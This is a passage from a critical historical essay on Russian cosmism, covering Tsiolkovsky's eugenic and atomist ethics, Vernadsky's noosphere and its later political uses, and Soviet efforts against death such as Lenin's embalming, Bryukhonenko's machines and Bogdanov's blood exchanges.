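Many educated people of the time wanted to control who had children. The English scientist Francis Galton named this program eugenics in 1883, and in 1907 Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law. Siddiqi sees the influence of Western eugenics in *Grief and Genius*, Tsiolkovsky's 1916 booklet on how a society could cultivate geniuses. Hagemeister instead points to occult writers such as Blavatsky, who wrote of higher races rising and of racial "failures of nature" dying out. Kaluga, where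 Tsiolkovsky lived, was a centre of her movement. Both explanations could be true, since Tsiolkovsky read widely and seldom named his sources.

Soviet eugenics does not explain the passage, because it hardly existed in 1918. According to Krementsov's *Science of the Future* (2018), eugenics had little support in Russia before the Revolution, but within a few years the country had a national eugenics society, research institutes and journals. The Bolsheviks liked the idea that humanity could direct its own evolution. However, Soviet eugenicists paid much less attention than their colleagues abroad to race mixing and the "hereditary unfit", and institutes for the study of crime even adopted the slogan that nobody is born a criminal. Tsiolkovsky, who was still calling in 1928 for a "battle against the procreation of defective people and animals", was therefore closer to the racial eugenics of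 the West than to the Soviet movement.

Few eugenicists shared his reason, though. They mostly argued that the unfit burdened everyone else or would spoil the nation's heredity, whereas Tsiolkovsky claimed that extinction would benefit the matter the extinct people were made of.

### Whether atoms have anything to gain

Tsiolkovsky tried not to give atoms minds. In *Theorems of Life* he calls it a deep misconception to credit them with memory or reason, and he compares an atom in the brain to a brick in a building. Memories depend on how the brain is built, while its atoms leave within months. On this account, an atom in a happy animal feels happy, but it remembers nothing of its last life and cannot look forward to the next. It is hard to see why a good past life should make this atom better off, or why its lives add up to one life.

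The selfish reason also seems to apply to the atoms rather than to the reader of the booklets, because the atoms that stand to gain will soon have left the reader's body. Tsiolkovsky accepted this and took comfort in it. He told readers not to fear the agony of death, because other atoms would be there to feel it. But by the same reasoning nobody has a selfish reason to save for old age, since an egoist has no lasting self to benefit. The argument then supports only an equal concern for every creature that can feel, which people can have without believing anything about atoms.

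It is also unclear how much each atom feels. If every atom in a brain feels all of the animal's joy, a human brain contains trillions of trillions of happy subjects, and an elephant matters more than a mouse partly because it has more atoms. If each atom feels only a fraction of the joy, something must combine the fractions. The psychologist William James had pointed out in 1890 that a hundred separate feelings do not add up to a single feeling.

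Even if atoms do have interests, Tsiolkovsky's astronomy implies that they face little future suffering. In 1935 he wrote that the suffering in the universe was as imperceptible as a speck of dust on a snow-white field. If so, an atom now on Earth can expect to spend nearly all its future lives in bliss, whatever people do here. This removes most of the self-interested argument for eugenics on Earth, including the version he made in 1918.

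### Whether replacement harms anyone

If advanced visitors painlessly killed the animals in a forest and replaced them with happier creatures, then on Tsiolkovsky's view nobody would have lost anything, because the atoms that made up the animals would still exist and would have better prospects.

But this argument applies equally to a contented person asleep in bed, if someone happier could take their place. Most people think that dying would deprive the sleeper of the rest of their life. The philosopher Peter Singer, who discussed the replacement of animals in *Practical Ethics* (1979), thought that it might be acceptable for creatures with no sense of their own future, but not for those who have plans and want to go on living. Tsiolkovsky's theory does not allow for this distinction, because it treats an animal or a person as a temporary arrangement of the things that matter.

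The plan to stop reproduction is less bad because it kills nobody, but it still harms living people who want children and are not allowed to have them. In both versions, Tsiolkovsky moves quickly from the claim that a creature's life contains suffering to the claim that the creature should not exist. He thought people could redesign their lungs and enlarge their brains, so he could have asked why they should not relieve suffering without getting rid of those who suffer.

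Tsiolkovsky noticed that his theory ignored what people had done with their lives. Near the end of *The Cosmic Philosophy* he found it unpleasant that those who start wars would enjoy the same bliss after death as Galileo or Giordano Bruno, and that victims would fare the same as executioners. He would have liked rewards and punishments, but could find no scientific basis for them.

### Who decides what is perfect

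Tsiolkovsky usually used "perfection" to mean a combination of intelligence, power, beauty, goodness and happiness. He expected these to go together, but his own essays give reasons to doubt it. In *Theorems of Life* he says that larger brains generally bring greater suffering as well as greater joy, and that insects feel little of either. In *Living Beings in the Cosmos* he warns that growing intelligence leads at first to pessimism, nervous trouble and early death, and only later to balance. Breeding for intelligence could therefore make the world more miserable for some time, and might never make it happier.

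The people in charge would also have to recognize merit, and Tsiolkovsky thought people were bad at this. In "Evaluation of people" (1934) he ranked types of people, with those whom the powerful kill young, such as Bruno, at the top. He put forgotten geniuses a little lower, such as Gregor Mendel, whose work on heredity went unnoticed until after his death. He placed conquerors and other worldly successes far down, and thought their reputations became negative once they died. If contemporaries so often misjudge the best people, they should not decide who may have children.

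Tsiolkovsky himself might have failed the test. He lost most of his hearing to scarlet fever as a boy. Harry Laughlin's 1922 model sterilization law, which several American states drew on, covered people with seriously impaired hearing if their condition seemed hereditary, and a board would have had to rely on Tsiolkovsky's word that fever had caused his hearing loss.

### Why nobody has cleared the Earth

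If advanced beings remove suffering wherever they find it, they should have removed it here. Tsiolkovsky recognized this problem and answered that perfect populations sometimes decline and need fresh stock, and that some young planets may produce better fruits than the old ones did. In his view, the advanced beings therefore leave a few promising planets alone, including the Earth.

The idea is not absurd, since plant breeders keep wild varieties for much the same purpose. But he had no evidence that perfect populations decline or that the Earth is unusually promising. His only reason for adding the exception was that the theory would otherwise be false, which makes it ad hoc. Any planet with suffering could be called promising, so finding one could not count against his theory. The exception also fits badly with his belief that higher beings already intervene in human affairs. According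 to Hagemeister, he thought they read people's thoughts and sent signs in the sky, several of which he claimed to have seen.

The exception also undermines his eugenics. If the Earth should be left alone despite its misery, because nobody can tell what it may yet produce, then so should the peoples he called the lowest. He did not extend this reasoning to Papuans.

### Admirers and critics

Hardly anyone argued about these ideas while Tsiolkovsky was alive. Siddiqi found no published commentary on the philosophical booklets in the Soviet press of the 1920s and 1930s. The writer Maxim Gorky received many of them, but nobody knows what he thought of them. After the Second World War, Soviet writers celebrated Tsiolkovsky's rocketry and avoided his philosophy. Some admirers still value the rocketry most. *Tsiolkovskii and Our Times* (Marov, 2008) calls the work on jet propulsion his principal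 and universally recognized achievement. Others value the philosophy. The editors of a 1991 Moscow collection of his essays called him a cosmic seer and said they wanted to break a conspiracy of silence about his views.

A sympathetic reader can find much compassion in Tsiolkovsky's writings. He was a vegetarian, and he worried about the pain of wild animals when few scientists did. He insisted that eliminating imperfect life should cause no suffering. In his 1935 essay "Non-resistance or struggle", he wanted society to isolate violent people only as far as safety required, and never to beat or humiliate them out of revenge.

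By 1992 Gavriushin, who had helped revive interest in the philosophy, was writing critically about Tsiolkovsky and the "mythology of technocracy". Hagemeister calls the consequences of this belief in progress monstrous and associates the image of the gardener with the language of totalitarian utopias. The image does resemble those that later regimes used to justify murder, but there is no sign that any of them took it from Tsiolkovsky.

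The compassion seems to have been genuine, but it does not answer the critics. Tsiolkovsky wanted to end suffering so completely that he was willing to eliminate the creatures who suffered, and he believed this was good for them. His theory gave him no way to count their elimination as a loss. He was not entirely comfortable with this. In the last paragraphs of *The Cosmic Philosophy* he observed that many rationalists still pray for their dead parents, spouses and children, although by his theory the dead no longer have any relatives. He saw no great harm in it, and thought science might yet turn out to be wrong.

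## The noosphere

The noosphere, from the Greek *noos* (mind), is the state of the biosphere in which human thought and work become the main force shaping it. The biosphere is the part of the Earth that living things occupy and shape. Vladimir Vernadsky did more than anyone else to establish the idea of the noosphere in Russia. Unlike Tsiolkovsky, he was an eminent scientist with an international career, and he limited his claims to the Earth and to what he thought geology could show. Politicians and officials later used the term for their own purposes.

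### A word from Paris

Vernadsky went to Paris in 1922 to lecture on geochemistry at the Sorbonne. He had taken the word "biosphere" from the Austrian geologist Eduard Suess and was developing it into a theory of how life shapes the Earth's chemistry. His listeners included Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist, and Édouard Le Roy, a mathematician and philosopher. In *Vernadsky's Biosphere, Teilhard's Noosphere, and Lovelock's Gaia*, Serafin thinks that their many discussions broadened the outlook of all three.

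The noosphere, one of the best-known ideas in the Russian tradition, got its name from two French Catholics, Teilhard and Le Roy. Teilhard used the word in an unpublished essay of the early 1920s, and Le Roy used it in lectures published as a book in 1927. Jasečková and Konvit (2021), in *Vernadského koncept noosféry a jeho pokračovanie* ("Vernadsky's Concept of the Noosphere and Its Continuation"), trace Vernadsky's first use of it to a letter of September 1936. He wrote there that he accepted Le Roy's idea, and that Le Roy had taken Vernadsky's concept of the biosphere further. Vernadsky's own words thus document influence in both directions, and such documentation is rare among the cosmists.

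Teilhard and Vernadsky meant different things by the noosphere. Teilhard saw evolution as a series of thresholds at which simple units joined into something more complex, from particles to molecules, cells, many-celled animals and societies. He expected human minds to join in the same way and form a thinking layer around the planet. He expected them eventually to converge at what he called the Omega Point, where humanity would meet God.

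Vernadsky's noosphere was a new state of the biosphere. Grinevald and Rispoli (2018), in *Vladimir Vernadsky and the Co-evolution of the Biosphere, the Noosphere*, describe it as a concrete material system that leaves traces in the Earth's chemistry. A chemist could therefore look for it in air, soil and rock, whereas no instrument could detect Teilhard's Omega Point. Vernadsky and Teilhard both wanted a scientific explanation of the same puzzle, which Le Roy had described as humanity being far more powerful than its place in zoology would suggest.

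Even Teilhard used the word loosely. Julian Huxley, who popularized the term "transhumanism", noted in his introduction to Teilhard's main book that "noosphere" sometimes meant all thinking beings and their relations with one another, and sometimes the body of ideas that people live in. He suggested calling the second the "noosystem", but the name did not catch on.

### Vernadsky's argument

Vernadsky set out his case in a short essay in 1943, when he was 80 and the German army was retreating from Russia. *American Scientist* published it in English as "The Biosphere and the Noosphere" in January 1945, the month he died. EBSCO's *Vernadsky Publishes The Biosphere* credits his son George, a historian at Yale, and the Yale ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson with bringing his work to American readers.

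Vernadsky started from "living matter", his term for all the organisms on Earth at a given time. He avoided the word "life" because he thought philosophers and religious writers had made it too vague for science. A single organism has almost no effect on the planet, but all of them together have an enormous one. Plants turn sunlight into chemical energy, and the oxygen they release forms the ozone that protects living things from the Sun's harmful rays. Organisms also keep carbon, calcium and many other elements moving between air, water and rock.

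Vernadsky believed that this movement of atoms tends to increase, because evolution favours species that add to it. He also followed the American geologist James Dwight Dana in thinking that nervous systems had grown more complex over geological time, with the human brain as the latest result.

Humans make up a tiny part of living matter. Their power comes from what Vernadsky called cultural biogeochemical energy, expressed in scientific thought, labour and social organization. Miners and engineers move elements that no other animal can use. Factories produce large quantities of metallic aluminium, which hardly exists in nature. Vernadsky compared this change with the first spread of forests, or of animals that build skeletons from calcium. He accepted that thought, which he considered neither matter nor energy, moves all this matter, but he could not explain how.

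Vernadsky concluded that humanity had become a "large-scale geological force" and now had to rebuild the biosphere "in the interest of freely thinking humanity as a single totality". *V.I. Vernadsky and the noosphere concept* (Oldfield and Shaw, 2006) quotes his statement that humankind can and must do this. He was confident that it would, because "our democratic ideals are in unison with the elemental geological processes".

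The essay combines a factual claim that people are changing the whole planet, a forecast that reason will prevail, and a norm that people should use their power for the good of all. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others.

### People as a geological force

The factual claim has held up well. Serafin cites a 1983 review in which an international scientific committee found that people were moving carbon, nitrogen, phosphorus and sulphur in amounts similar to those in natural cycles. In 2023 another international team found that human activity had pushed six of the nine processes that keep the planet habitable past their safe limits. According to the Russian weekly Argumenty Nedeli (2026), the world hardly noticed. A 2025 assessment led by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research added a seventh process, ocean acidification.

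War and nuclear weapons support the claim too. The First World War used up so many raw materials that Vernadsky helped found a commission in 1915 to look for new sources in Russia. Nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s left plutonium in lake beds and ice around the world. Some geologists wanted to use it to mark the start of the Anthropocene, a proposed epoch of human influence on the planet. Their colleagues voted the proposal down in 2024, but the dispute was mainly about where to draw geological boundaries, and few doubted human influence.

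Grinevald and Rispoli nevertheless doubt that Vernadsky was a forerunner of the Anthropocene idea. Its supporters stress the damage people have done, whereas he wrote very little about pollution and expected the noosphere to bring a new morality.

### Whether reason is winning

Vernadsky's forecast has held up less well. He was right in 1943 that Hitler would lose, but Stalin's army did most of the fighting in Europe, and nothing about the outcome suggests that geological processes favor democracy. Wars have continued since then, many of them between scientifically advanced countries.

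Nuclear weapons are a harder case to judge. Vernadsky had high hopes for atomic energy but also feared it, and asked as early as 1922 whether people would use it for good or to destroy themselves. He died seven months before the bombing of Hiroshima. Since 1945 nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war, and the world's stockpiles have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. This is only weak evidence for the forecast, because even if the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year since 1945, the world would still have had about a 45 percent chance of avoiding one.

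The response to ozone depletion is the best example in support of Vernadsky's optimism. One source of that optimism was the Second Polar Year of 1932–33, in which scientists from forty nations took measurements together, including some of ozone. In 1974 chemists warned that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the layer is slowly recovering. But manufacturers had affordable substitutes for those gases. Coal and oil have been much harder to replace, and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were still at record levels in the mid-2020s, decades after scientists explained the danger.

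Aksenov (2021), in *V. I. Vernadsky*, is more hopeful. He argues that modern "informational humanity" already practises the noosphere, and he cites the Sustainable Development Goals that the United Nations adopted in 2015. However, the UN reported in 2025 that only about a third of the targets were on track or making even moderate progress. The goals are therefore better evidence that governments can agree on what reason requires than that they can do it.

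### What people should do with their power

The norm does not depend on the forecast, because people may have a duty to manage the planet wisely even if they will probably fail. But Vernadsky moves too quickly from having power over the planet to having the right to rebuild it. More than two billion years ago, microbes filled the air with oxygen and probably killed many of the organisms then alive. They were a geological force, but nobody thinks this gave them rights or duties. If people have a special responsibility, it is because they can foresee the effects of their actions and choose otherwise.

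The norm is attractive but gives little guidance in war. Vernadsky thought scientists were morally responsible for destructive uses of their work. Many of the physicists who built the atomic bomb did so because they feared that Hitler would get one first. They could have said that they were defending freely thinking humanity, and so could a physicist who refused to work on the bomb.

When applied to pollution, the idea of the noosphere leaves open whether other species matter for their own sake. It seems to give people no reason to protect a lake they have no use for. Serafin contrasts the noosphere with the Gaia hypothesis of the British chemist James Lovelock, which treats the Earth as a self-regulating system with humans at its edge. Vernadsky put humans at the centre and in charge. This doesn't commit him to anything like Tsiolkovsky's plan to clear the planet of animals, and he thought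 people could meet their needs without damaging the systems that support life. Oldfield and Shaw see some value in his approach because it makes people ask what kind of influence they want to have, while environmentalists usually talk only about having less.

### A law of nature or a choice

In 1938 Vernadsky wrote that the rebuilding of the biosphere was "not an accidental phenomenon dependent on the will of humankind", and that evolution had been preparing it for hundreds of millions of years. Yet he ended the 1943 essay by writing that the future "is in our hands". It is hard to see how the future can be in our hands if the process does not depend on human will. Jasečková and Konvit also point out that Vernadsky sometimes described the noosphere as having arrived and sometimes as still to come.

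The historian Georgy Levit tries to resolve this with the biologist Francisco Ayala's idea that a process can have a general direction without a fixed end. Oldfield and Shaw similarly argue that the noosphere arrives whether or not people want it, and that human choices become decisive only afterwards. In the same way, children do not choose to grow strong enough to hurt somebody, but they can then choose whether to do it.

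Vernadsky seems best read as claiming that nature guarantees only that people will become powerful. This fits his warning that humanity has an enormous future if it does not use its reason and labour to destroy itself, and his remark that good and evil are both products of the noosphere. But it undermines his confidence, because a nuclear war could then happen in the noosphere, and the laws of geology would give democratic ideals no special support.

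Even the arrival of the noosphere may not have been inevitable. Levit finds little evidence that evolution must produce intelligence, let alone science. He also argues that Vernadsky had no right to treat the tendency of living things to move more and more atoms as a universal law, because it is a generalization from observations. Life existed on Earth for more than three billion years before one species developed science, and a single case cannot show whether this was inevitable or luck.

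The word "noosphere" names both a scientific concept and a philosophical idea. *V.I. Vernadsky's noosphere idea*, an article on how to interpret the term, traces this ambiguity to Vernadsky's unfinished book *Scientific Thought as a Planetary Phenomenon*. The critic L. V. Fesenkova argues that he abandoned the standpoint of a natural scientist and built his worldview into the concept, which may be no more than a beautiful myth. In his defence, Vernadsky never called the noosphere a theory.

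### Moiseev's limits

Nikita Moiseev (1917–2000), a Soviet mathematician whose group modelled nuclear winter, made the most important revision to Vernadsky's idea. Vernadsky had believed that only the physical limits of the biosphere constrained human development. Moiseev thought people would be in danger long before they reached those limits, because the biosphere regulates itself and could change abruptly if they disturbed it too much.

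He called his alternative co-evolution. Jasečková and Konvit quote his definition as a development of humanity that does not destroy the stability of the biosphere. The first step is to find the values of the biosphere's main characteristics at which its evolution would change course. Societies must then organize their life and work to avoid reaching those values. Soviet researchers attempted the first step with computer models. For example, they studied how cutting down a quarter of the world's forests would affect the carbon cycle, and whether doing so over sixty years instead of thirty would make a difference.

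Moiseev called the resulting rule the ecological imperative. It sets a boundary that humanity must not cross under any circumstances and requires a scientific assessment of the consequences before any project that changes nature. He thought that people would need a new morality, shared by the whole planet, as well as knowledge, before they would accept the limits.

He still regarded the passage to the noosphere as a natural process, but he gave reason a smaller role. He saw it as only a participant, subject to the same laws as everything else, and thought nature would respond to people by its own rules, most of which they did not know. Near the end of his life he warned that one ill-considered step could cause human extinction.

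Moiseev's version clearly improves on Vernadsky's because it replaces a promise with conditions that scientists can study and societies can fail to meet. It resembles later work on planetary limits, though the resemblance alone does not show that anyone borrowed from Moiseev. However, scientists rarely know exactly where a threshold lies, and some kinds of damage get steadily worse without reaching one. Somebody then has to decide how wide a safety margin to leave, and an absolute rule cannot settle the dispute that may follow between a poor country that wants to burn coal and a rich one.

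Moiseev hoped that a "collective intellect", a worldwide system for sharing information, would supervise co-evolution. He called this a constructive utopia but did not explain how people could overrule the system if it went wrong. The philosopher Arkady Ursul (1936–2020) went further, imagining a future society in which collective reason, aided by computer networks and artificial intelligence, would guide both social and natural development.

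Other Russian scientists thought the world was moving in the opposite direction from a noosphere. The microbiologist Georgy Zavarzin wrote of a "cacosphere", from the Greek for "bad", which people create when they pursue immediate needs and cannot foresee the results. He compared such people with termites on the African savanna, which eventually destroy even the fertile soil.

### From communism to sustainable development

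Vernadsky had been a leading liberal before the Revolution and never became a Marxist. In the 1930s the standard Soviet opinion was that he was a brilliant scientist but a poor politician and philosopher, but by the 1960s his idea of the noosphere had become popular among Soviet scientists. Myznikova (2023), in *Different Ways of Thinking Globally*, draws on the political scientist Joan DeBardeleben to explain why. Marxists held that history moves towards communism according to laws, and the idea of the noosphere seemed to extend those laws back into geology.

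This use kept the lawlike part of Vernadsky's thought and dropped the free thinking. Grinevald and Rispoli report that communist ideologists suppressed his social and philosophical ideas, and that *Scientific Thought as a Planetary Phenomenon* appeared only in 1978, in a censored form. They also say that his ideas were banned until Gorbachev's reforms of the 1980s, which is hard to reconcile with the revival they date to the 1960s. The authorities probably tolerated his scientific work long before they tolerated his political ideas.

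The noosphere entered Russian government policy in 1996, in a presidential decree on the country's transition to sustainable development. The decree described a future noosphere in which people would measure national and individual wealth by "spiritual values" and live in harmony with the environment. Later drafts of the sustainable development strategy described three stages of development, with the noosphere as the last. In 2000, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries, Vladimir Putin called the noosphere the foundation of sustainable development.

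Oldfield and Shaw find that these documents misread Vernadsky. Governments can adopt or drop sustainable development as a policy, but his noosphere was a stage of evolution that nobody could introduce by decree. He guaranteed only that humans would become the dominant force, not that society and nature would be in balance, and he based his idea on science, without appealing to spiritual values. Oldfield and Shaw suspect that the authorities cared less about accuracy than about improving the image of a country with a poor environmental record.

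Companies also used the name. Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, set up a Vernadsky Ecological Foundation, which publishes a journal called *Noosphere*. According to Myznikova, the foundation's director said in 2003 that Gazprom and Vernadsky had a lot in common, and that when large corporations harm the environment, they "do it consciously" and calculate the damage in advance. Vernadsky also wanted people to act on the planet consciously, but he presumably wanted them to calculate the damage in order to avoid it.

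### The nooscope

In August 2016 Putin appointed a little-known official, Anton Vaino, as his chief of staff. Journalists soon found a 2012 article under Vaino's name, "The Capitalization of the Future", about a device called the nooscope. MoneyWeek's *Anton Vaino's recipe for global domination* summarizes the article's claim that the economy and society have become "too complex to manage by traditional means". The nooscope would help by detecting changes in the noosphere. Litvinova (2016), in *The Weird Science and New Kremlin Chief of Staff*, reports that it was supposed to use a network of "spatial scanners" and register, among other things, "the unseen".

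*Market Code*, another 2012 article, by Vaino, Anton Kobyakov and Viktor Sarayev, gives a better idea of what this might mean in practice. It discusses a technology for monitoring electronic messages and transactions. The technology would link an operation to a particular person or company, place and time, and uncover the plans of hidden groups, including groups only beginning to form. If bursts of messages tended to come before share prices moved on a government decision, analysts could suspect insider trading. If the bursts coincided with terrorist attacks, analysts could look for the attackers' supporters.

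Banks and security services already do much of this without referring to the noosphere. The article is more revealing about who would be in control. The three men write that in the near future "designers of time" will steer by the nooscope, following rules that an elite or "superclass" will create. They do not say how anyone else could challenge these rules.

There is no good evidence that the nooscope ever existed. Sarayev told the BBC that he and his colleagues had invented it, just as Newton had invented the telescope and Leeuwenhoek the microscope. He said it scans transactions between people, things and money, but gave no further details. The 2012 article claims 50 patents but identifies none of them. Litvinova quotes the philosopher Kirill Martynov, who called the article nonsense, and the historian Alexander Etkind, who read it as a kind of utopia about controlling things that nobody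 can control. The biologist Mikhail Gelfand wondered whether Vaino had written it at all, since Russian officials often sign other people's academic work. The article is therefore only weak evidence of Vaino's beliefs and provides no evidence of the Russian state's capabilities.

The nooscope shows how far the meaning of "noosphere" had shifted since Vernadsky. He wanted freely thinking people to take charge of nature, whereas the nooscope would let a few people keep watch on everyone else.

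### A word without a fixed meaning

Myznikova concludes that "noosphere" has become a "floating signifier" in Russian discussions of the environment, a term people use to mean whatever suits them. In her view, Vernadsky's materialist idea, which concerned all humanity, has given way to a more esoteric and nationalist one. Since the invasion of Ukraine, for example, some Russian businesses have cited him to argue that environmental and social standards for companies originated in Russia rather than the West.

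Her article is short and relies on selected examples, but Oldfield and Shaw had reached a similar verdict on the policy documents seventeen years earlier. There are exceptions, such as a 2022 draft government strategy on "nature-like" technologies, which she notes defined the noosphere almost as Vernadsky had. Vernadsky is also partly to blame for the misreading, since he died before he could develop the idea and his optimism made it easy to mistake the noosphere for a promise of harmony.

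Vernadsky's universal meaning is most clearly lost in writing about the war in Ukraine. In July 2026 the nationalist writer Alexander Prokhanov published *The Noosphere Will Win*, a column urging Russians to keep faith in victory. He quoted a wartime diary in which Vernadsky supposedly listed the cities that had fallen to the Germans and repeated after each that the noosphere would win. Prokhanov gave no source for the passage. Whether or not it is genuine, he used it to support faith in "a mystical Russian victory", while Vernadsky, in his 1943 essay, had placed his hopes in humanity as a single whole.

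## Soviet and Russian attempts to defeat death

Vernadsky expected human reason to transform the planet, but unlike some of his contemporaries, he did not expect it to stop people from dying. Fedorov had left the work of raising the dead to future researchers, and in the 1920s a few Soviet doctors, some with government money, began experiments that looked a little like that work. Some of what they did became ordinary medicine, but the parts that had excited people seldom did.

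### The Biocosmists' right to exist

The Biocosmists, the anarchist poets around Alexander Svyatogor, had no laboratory, but they demanded immortality as a right. ArtReview's *Russian Cosmism* (2018) quotes their 1922 manifesto, which listed two basic human rights: "the right to exist (immortality, resurrection, rejuvenation)" and freedom to move in cosmic space.

Svyatogor gave his reasons in twelve clauses, published in English as Svyatogor (2015), *Our Affirmations*. He thought fear of death makes people timid and dishonest, and that death is at the root of private property and of hostility between classes and nations. He considered spatial confinement the secondary root of evil, because it ties people to a home town, a state or a race. Even internationalism seemed narrow to him, since it covers only one planet. He therefore expected the Revolution to adopt immortality and space travel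 as goals.

People hoard money because they fear old age, and they fight over what they will leave to their children. But people who lived forever would have a longer future to provide for, so they might hoard more. Death also limits how long anyone can hold power. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners.

Fedorov had spoken of a duty to the dead, but the Biocosmists demanded immortality for themselves. According to *The Immortality of Man and Bodily Transformations*, a study of their writing, they rejected his "doctrine of fathers" and put their hopes in changing the living body. Svyatogor kept resurrection in his program, but mainly to bring back immortals who died by accident, and only secondarily to revive people who had lived before.

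The Biocosmists also hoped for anabiosis, or suspended animation. The Russian physicist Porfiry Bakhmetyev had chilled insects and bats before the First World War and revived some of them. Atlas Obscura describes a 14-page poem by the Biocosmist Alexander Yaroslavsky about freezing people while others remade the world. The Soviet authorities shot Yaroslavsky at the Solovki prison camp in 1930.

### Why the Bolsheviks kept Lenin's body

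Lenin died on 21 January 1924. According to Tarasov's *Why Isn't Lenin Buried?*, the funeral commission, led by the secret police chief Felix Dzerzhinsky, at first wanted to keep his body on view for about a month, so that people who could not reach Moscow in time could say goodbye. By late February the body was decaying, and the commission was leaning towards burial. This account is less exotic than the story, still in circulation, that the Bolsheviks preserved the body so that scientists could one day bring him back.

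Some leaders wanted to freeze Lenin's body. The trade minister, Leonid Krasin, got permission to buy refrigeration equipment in Germany, according to The Moscow Times' *In the Flesh*. The Central Committee voted for freezing in March, as London Review of Books' *Lenin's Embalmers* reports, but by then an architect painting the corpse in watercolour had recorded nine tones of decomposing flesh. Vladimir Vorobyov, an anatomist from Kharkiv, offered to embalm it instead. The party announced its decision on 25 March, and he started work the next day.

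The story that Lenin was preserved so that he could be resurrected has some basis. The Bolshevik writer Mikhail Olminsky recalled that Krasin, speaking at a comrade's funeral in 1921, predicted that science would one day be able to resurrect great historical figures. The American historian Nina Tumarkin argued that Fedorov's philosophy had inspired the preservation of Lenin. Some English-language books also call the funeral commission the "Immortalization Commission", although its Russian name referred only to perpetuating Lenin's memory.

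This is evidence of what Krasin believed, but not of what the party intended. The party abandoned his plan to freeze the body. Doctors had already removed the brain and other organs at the autopsy, and a Moscow institute later cut the brain into about 30,000 slices to look for signs of genius. People who expected to revive Lenin would hardly have done that. In *Form versus Matter*, the anthropologist Alexei Yurchak, who interviewed the scientists responsible for the body, regards the supposed plan to revive Lenin as pure speculation. When he asked the anatomist Yuri Lopukhin about it, Lopukhin chuckled and said that the body had changed too much for anyone to bring it back to life.

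Scientists have worked to keep Lenin's body from changing shape. About every eighteen months they close the mausoleum and soak the body for weeks in baths of glycerine, potassium acetate and other chemicals. They also inject substitutes for the natural fats that turn liquid and leak out, such as an early mixture of paraffin, glycerine and carotene. In 1943 the embalmer Boris Zbarsky told the health minister that all the fat would eventually be artificial. Yurchak and Platt's *Lenin's Bodies & Buildings* includes an estimate by the magazine *Vlast* that only 23 percent of the original body remained.

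Fedorov wanted to recover the original particles of the dead, whereas Lenin's embalmers have preserved the form of his body but not its original particles. They also maintain parts that no visitor sees, such as the heels and joints. Yurchak infers from this that they were not only making propaganda but also maintaining a symbol of Leninism, the doctrine to which every Soviet leader had to appeal. Scientific American's *Lenin's Body Improves with Age* reports that Soviet leaders publicized the scientists' role to avoid comparison with the relics of saints.

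### Severed heads and stopped hearts

Sergei Bryukhonenko, a Moscow doctor, wanted to keep organs alive outside the body so that he could study how they work. In 1925 he showed a congress of pathologists a machine he called the autojektor. According to Salon's *Russians who raised the dead*, an extract from a popular book by Frank Swain, two electric pumps drew used blood from a dog's severed head, passed it through a chamber that warmed it and added oxygen, and returned it to the head. After about 100 minutes the blood clotted and the head died.

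In 1926 Bryukhonenko took a step that mattered more to surgeons when he stopped a dog's heart and kept blood flowing through its whole body for two hours. The medical review *Evolution of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* identifies this as the first documented case of a machine taking over an entire animal's circulation. According to the review, isolated lungs oxygenated the blood, and Bryukhonenko's artificial oxygenator came into use only in 1936. This differs from Swain's account of a glass chamber, and the review is probably the better guide to the engineering.

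Until 1937 the surgeon Nikolai Terebinsky used Bryukhonenko's machine to operate on the heart valves of animals. John Gibbon developed his own heart-lung machine in Philadelphia between 1937 and 1953, when he used it in the first successful operation of its kind on a person. Bryukhonenko's device clearly came first, but that does not show that Gibbon took the idea from him.

Newspapers were more interested in the heads. By 1929 American students were reading that one had survived for three and a half hours, and George Bernard Shaw joked that he was tempted to have his own cut off so he could dictate plays without dressing or eating. J. B. S. Haldane, the author of *Daedalus*, introduced a 1940 film of the Soviet experiments to English-speaking audiences.

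Bryukhonenko's machine kept a head alive by replacing its blood supply, and the animals that he and his colleagues revived had usually been without circulation for only minutes, so none of this raised the dead. Swain also writes that in 1934 Bryukhonenko connected the machine to the corpse of a man who had hanged himself three hours earlier, and that the man opened his eyes and stared at the doctors before they switched the machine off in horror. A heartbeat is believable, since the physiologist Aleksei Kuliabko had restarted an infant's heart two days after death. The stare is much harder to believe, because at normal body temperature the brain suffers severe damage within minutes of losing its blood supply.

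In 1936 Vladimir Negovsky, who had worked under Bryukhonenko, opened a Moscow laboratory to study how the body dies and at what stage doctors can still reverse the process. His team pumped blood into an artery towards the heart while ventilating the lungs, and during the Second World War they used the method to revive wounded soldiers whose hearts had stopped. Negovsky later named the field he had founded "reanimatology". It succeeded partly because he accepted that doctors had only minutes to revive a patient.

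### Bogdanov's theory of shared blood

Alexander Bogdanov, a doctor and novelist, hoped to use blood to slow or even reverse ageing. He helped found the Bolshevik party and for several years was second in influence only to Lenin, who then drove him out over politics and philosophy. His novel *Red Star* (1908) describes Martians who live long lives in a communist society and regularly exchange blood.

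Bogdanov called this "physiological collectivism". The Nation's *The Strange and Often Radical Pursuit of Immortality in Russia*, a review of a book by the anthropologist Anya Bernstein, describes it as a kind of communism of the body, in which everyone would share equally in society's health.

Alexander Bogdanov based his case for blood exchange on tektology, his general science of organization, which treats every system as a whole whose parts affect one another. New Humanist's *From Soviet scientists to tech moguls* describes how he applied it to ageing in 1922. Doctors treated the symptoms of old age one at a time, but he thought ageing affected the entire body, so a remedy would have to as well. Blood reaches every organ, and he expected that if an older and a younger person exchanged it, the older one would gain youthful vigour and the younger one would gain immunity to diseases the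 older one had survived.

Bogdanov recognized that old blood might age the young, but argued that young bodies are so good at absorbing and transforming things that they would overcome any harm. His collectivist case for the exchange depended on this, because otherwise it would be a one-way transfer from the young to the old. He also admitted that blood could carry disease.

### Twelve exchanges

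Bogdanov began exchanging blood privately with friends as early as 1923, according to Howell's (2011) review of Krementsov's *A Martian Stranded on Earth*. His volunteers included students, his wife and Lenin's sister Maria. In 1926 the government gave him an institute of blood transfusion, which Howell describes as the first in the world. *«Physiological collectivism» of Alexander Bogdanov*, a study by the historian Alla Morozova, attributes this generosity towards a disgraced rival of Lenin mainly to a wish to keep him busy and away from politics.

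Bogdanov was pleased with the early results. By the usual account, he noted that his eyesight had improved and that he had stopped going bald. Krasin wrote to his wife that Bogdanov looked seven or even ten years younger.

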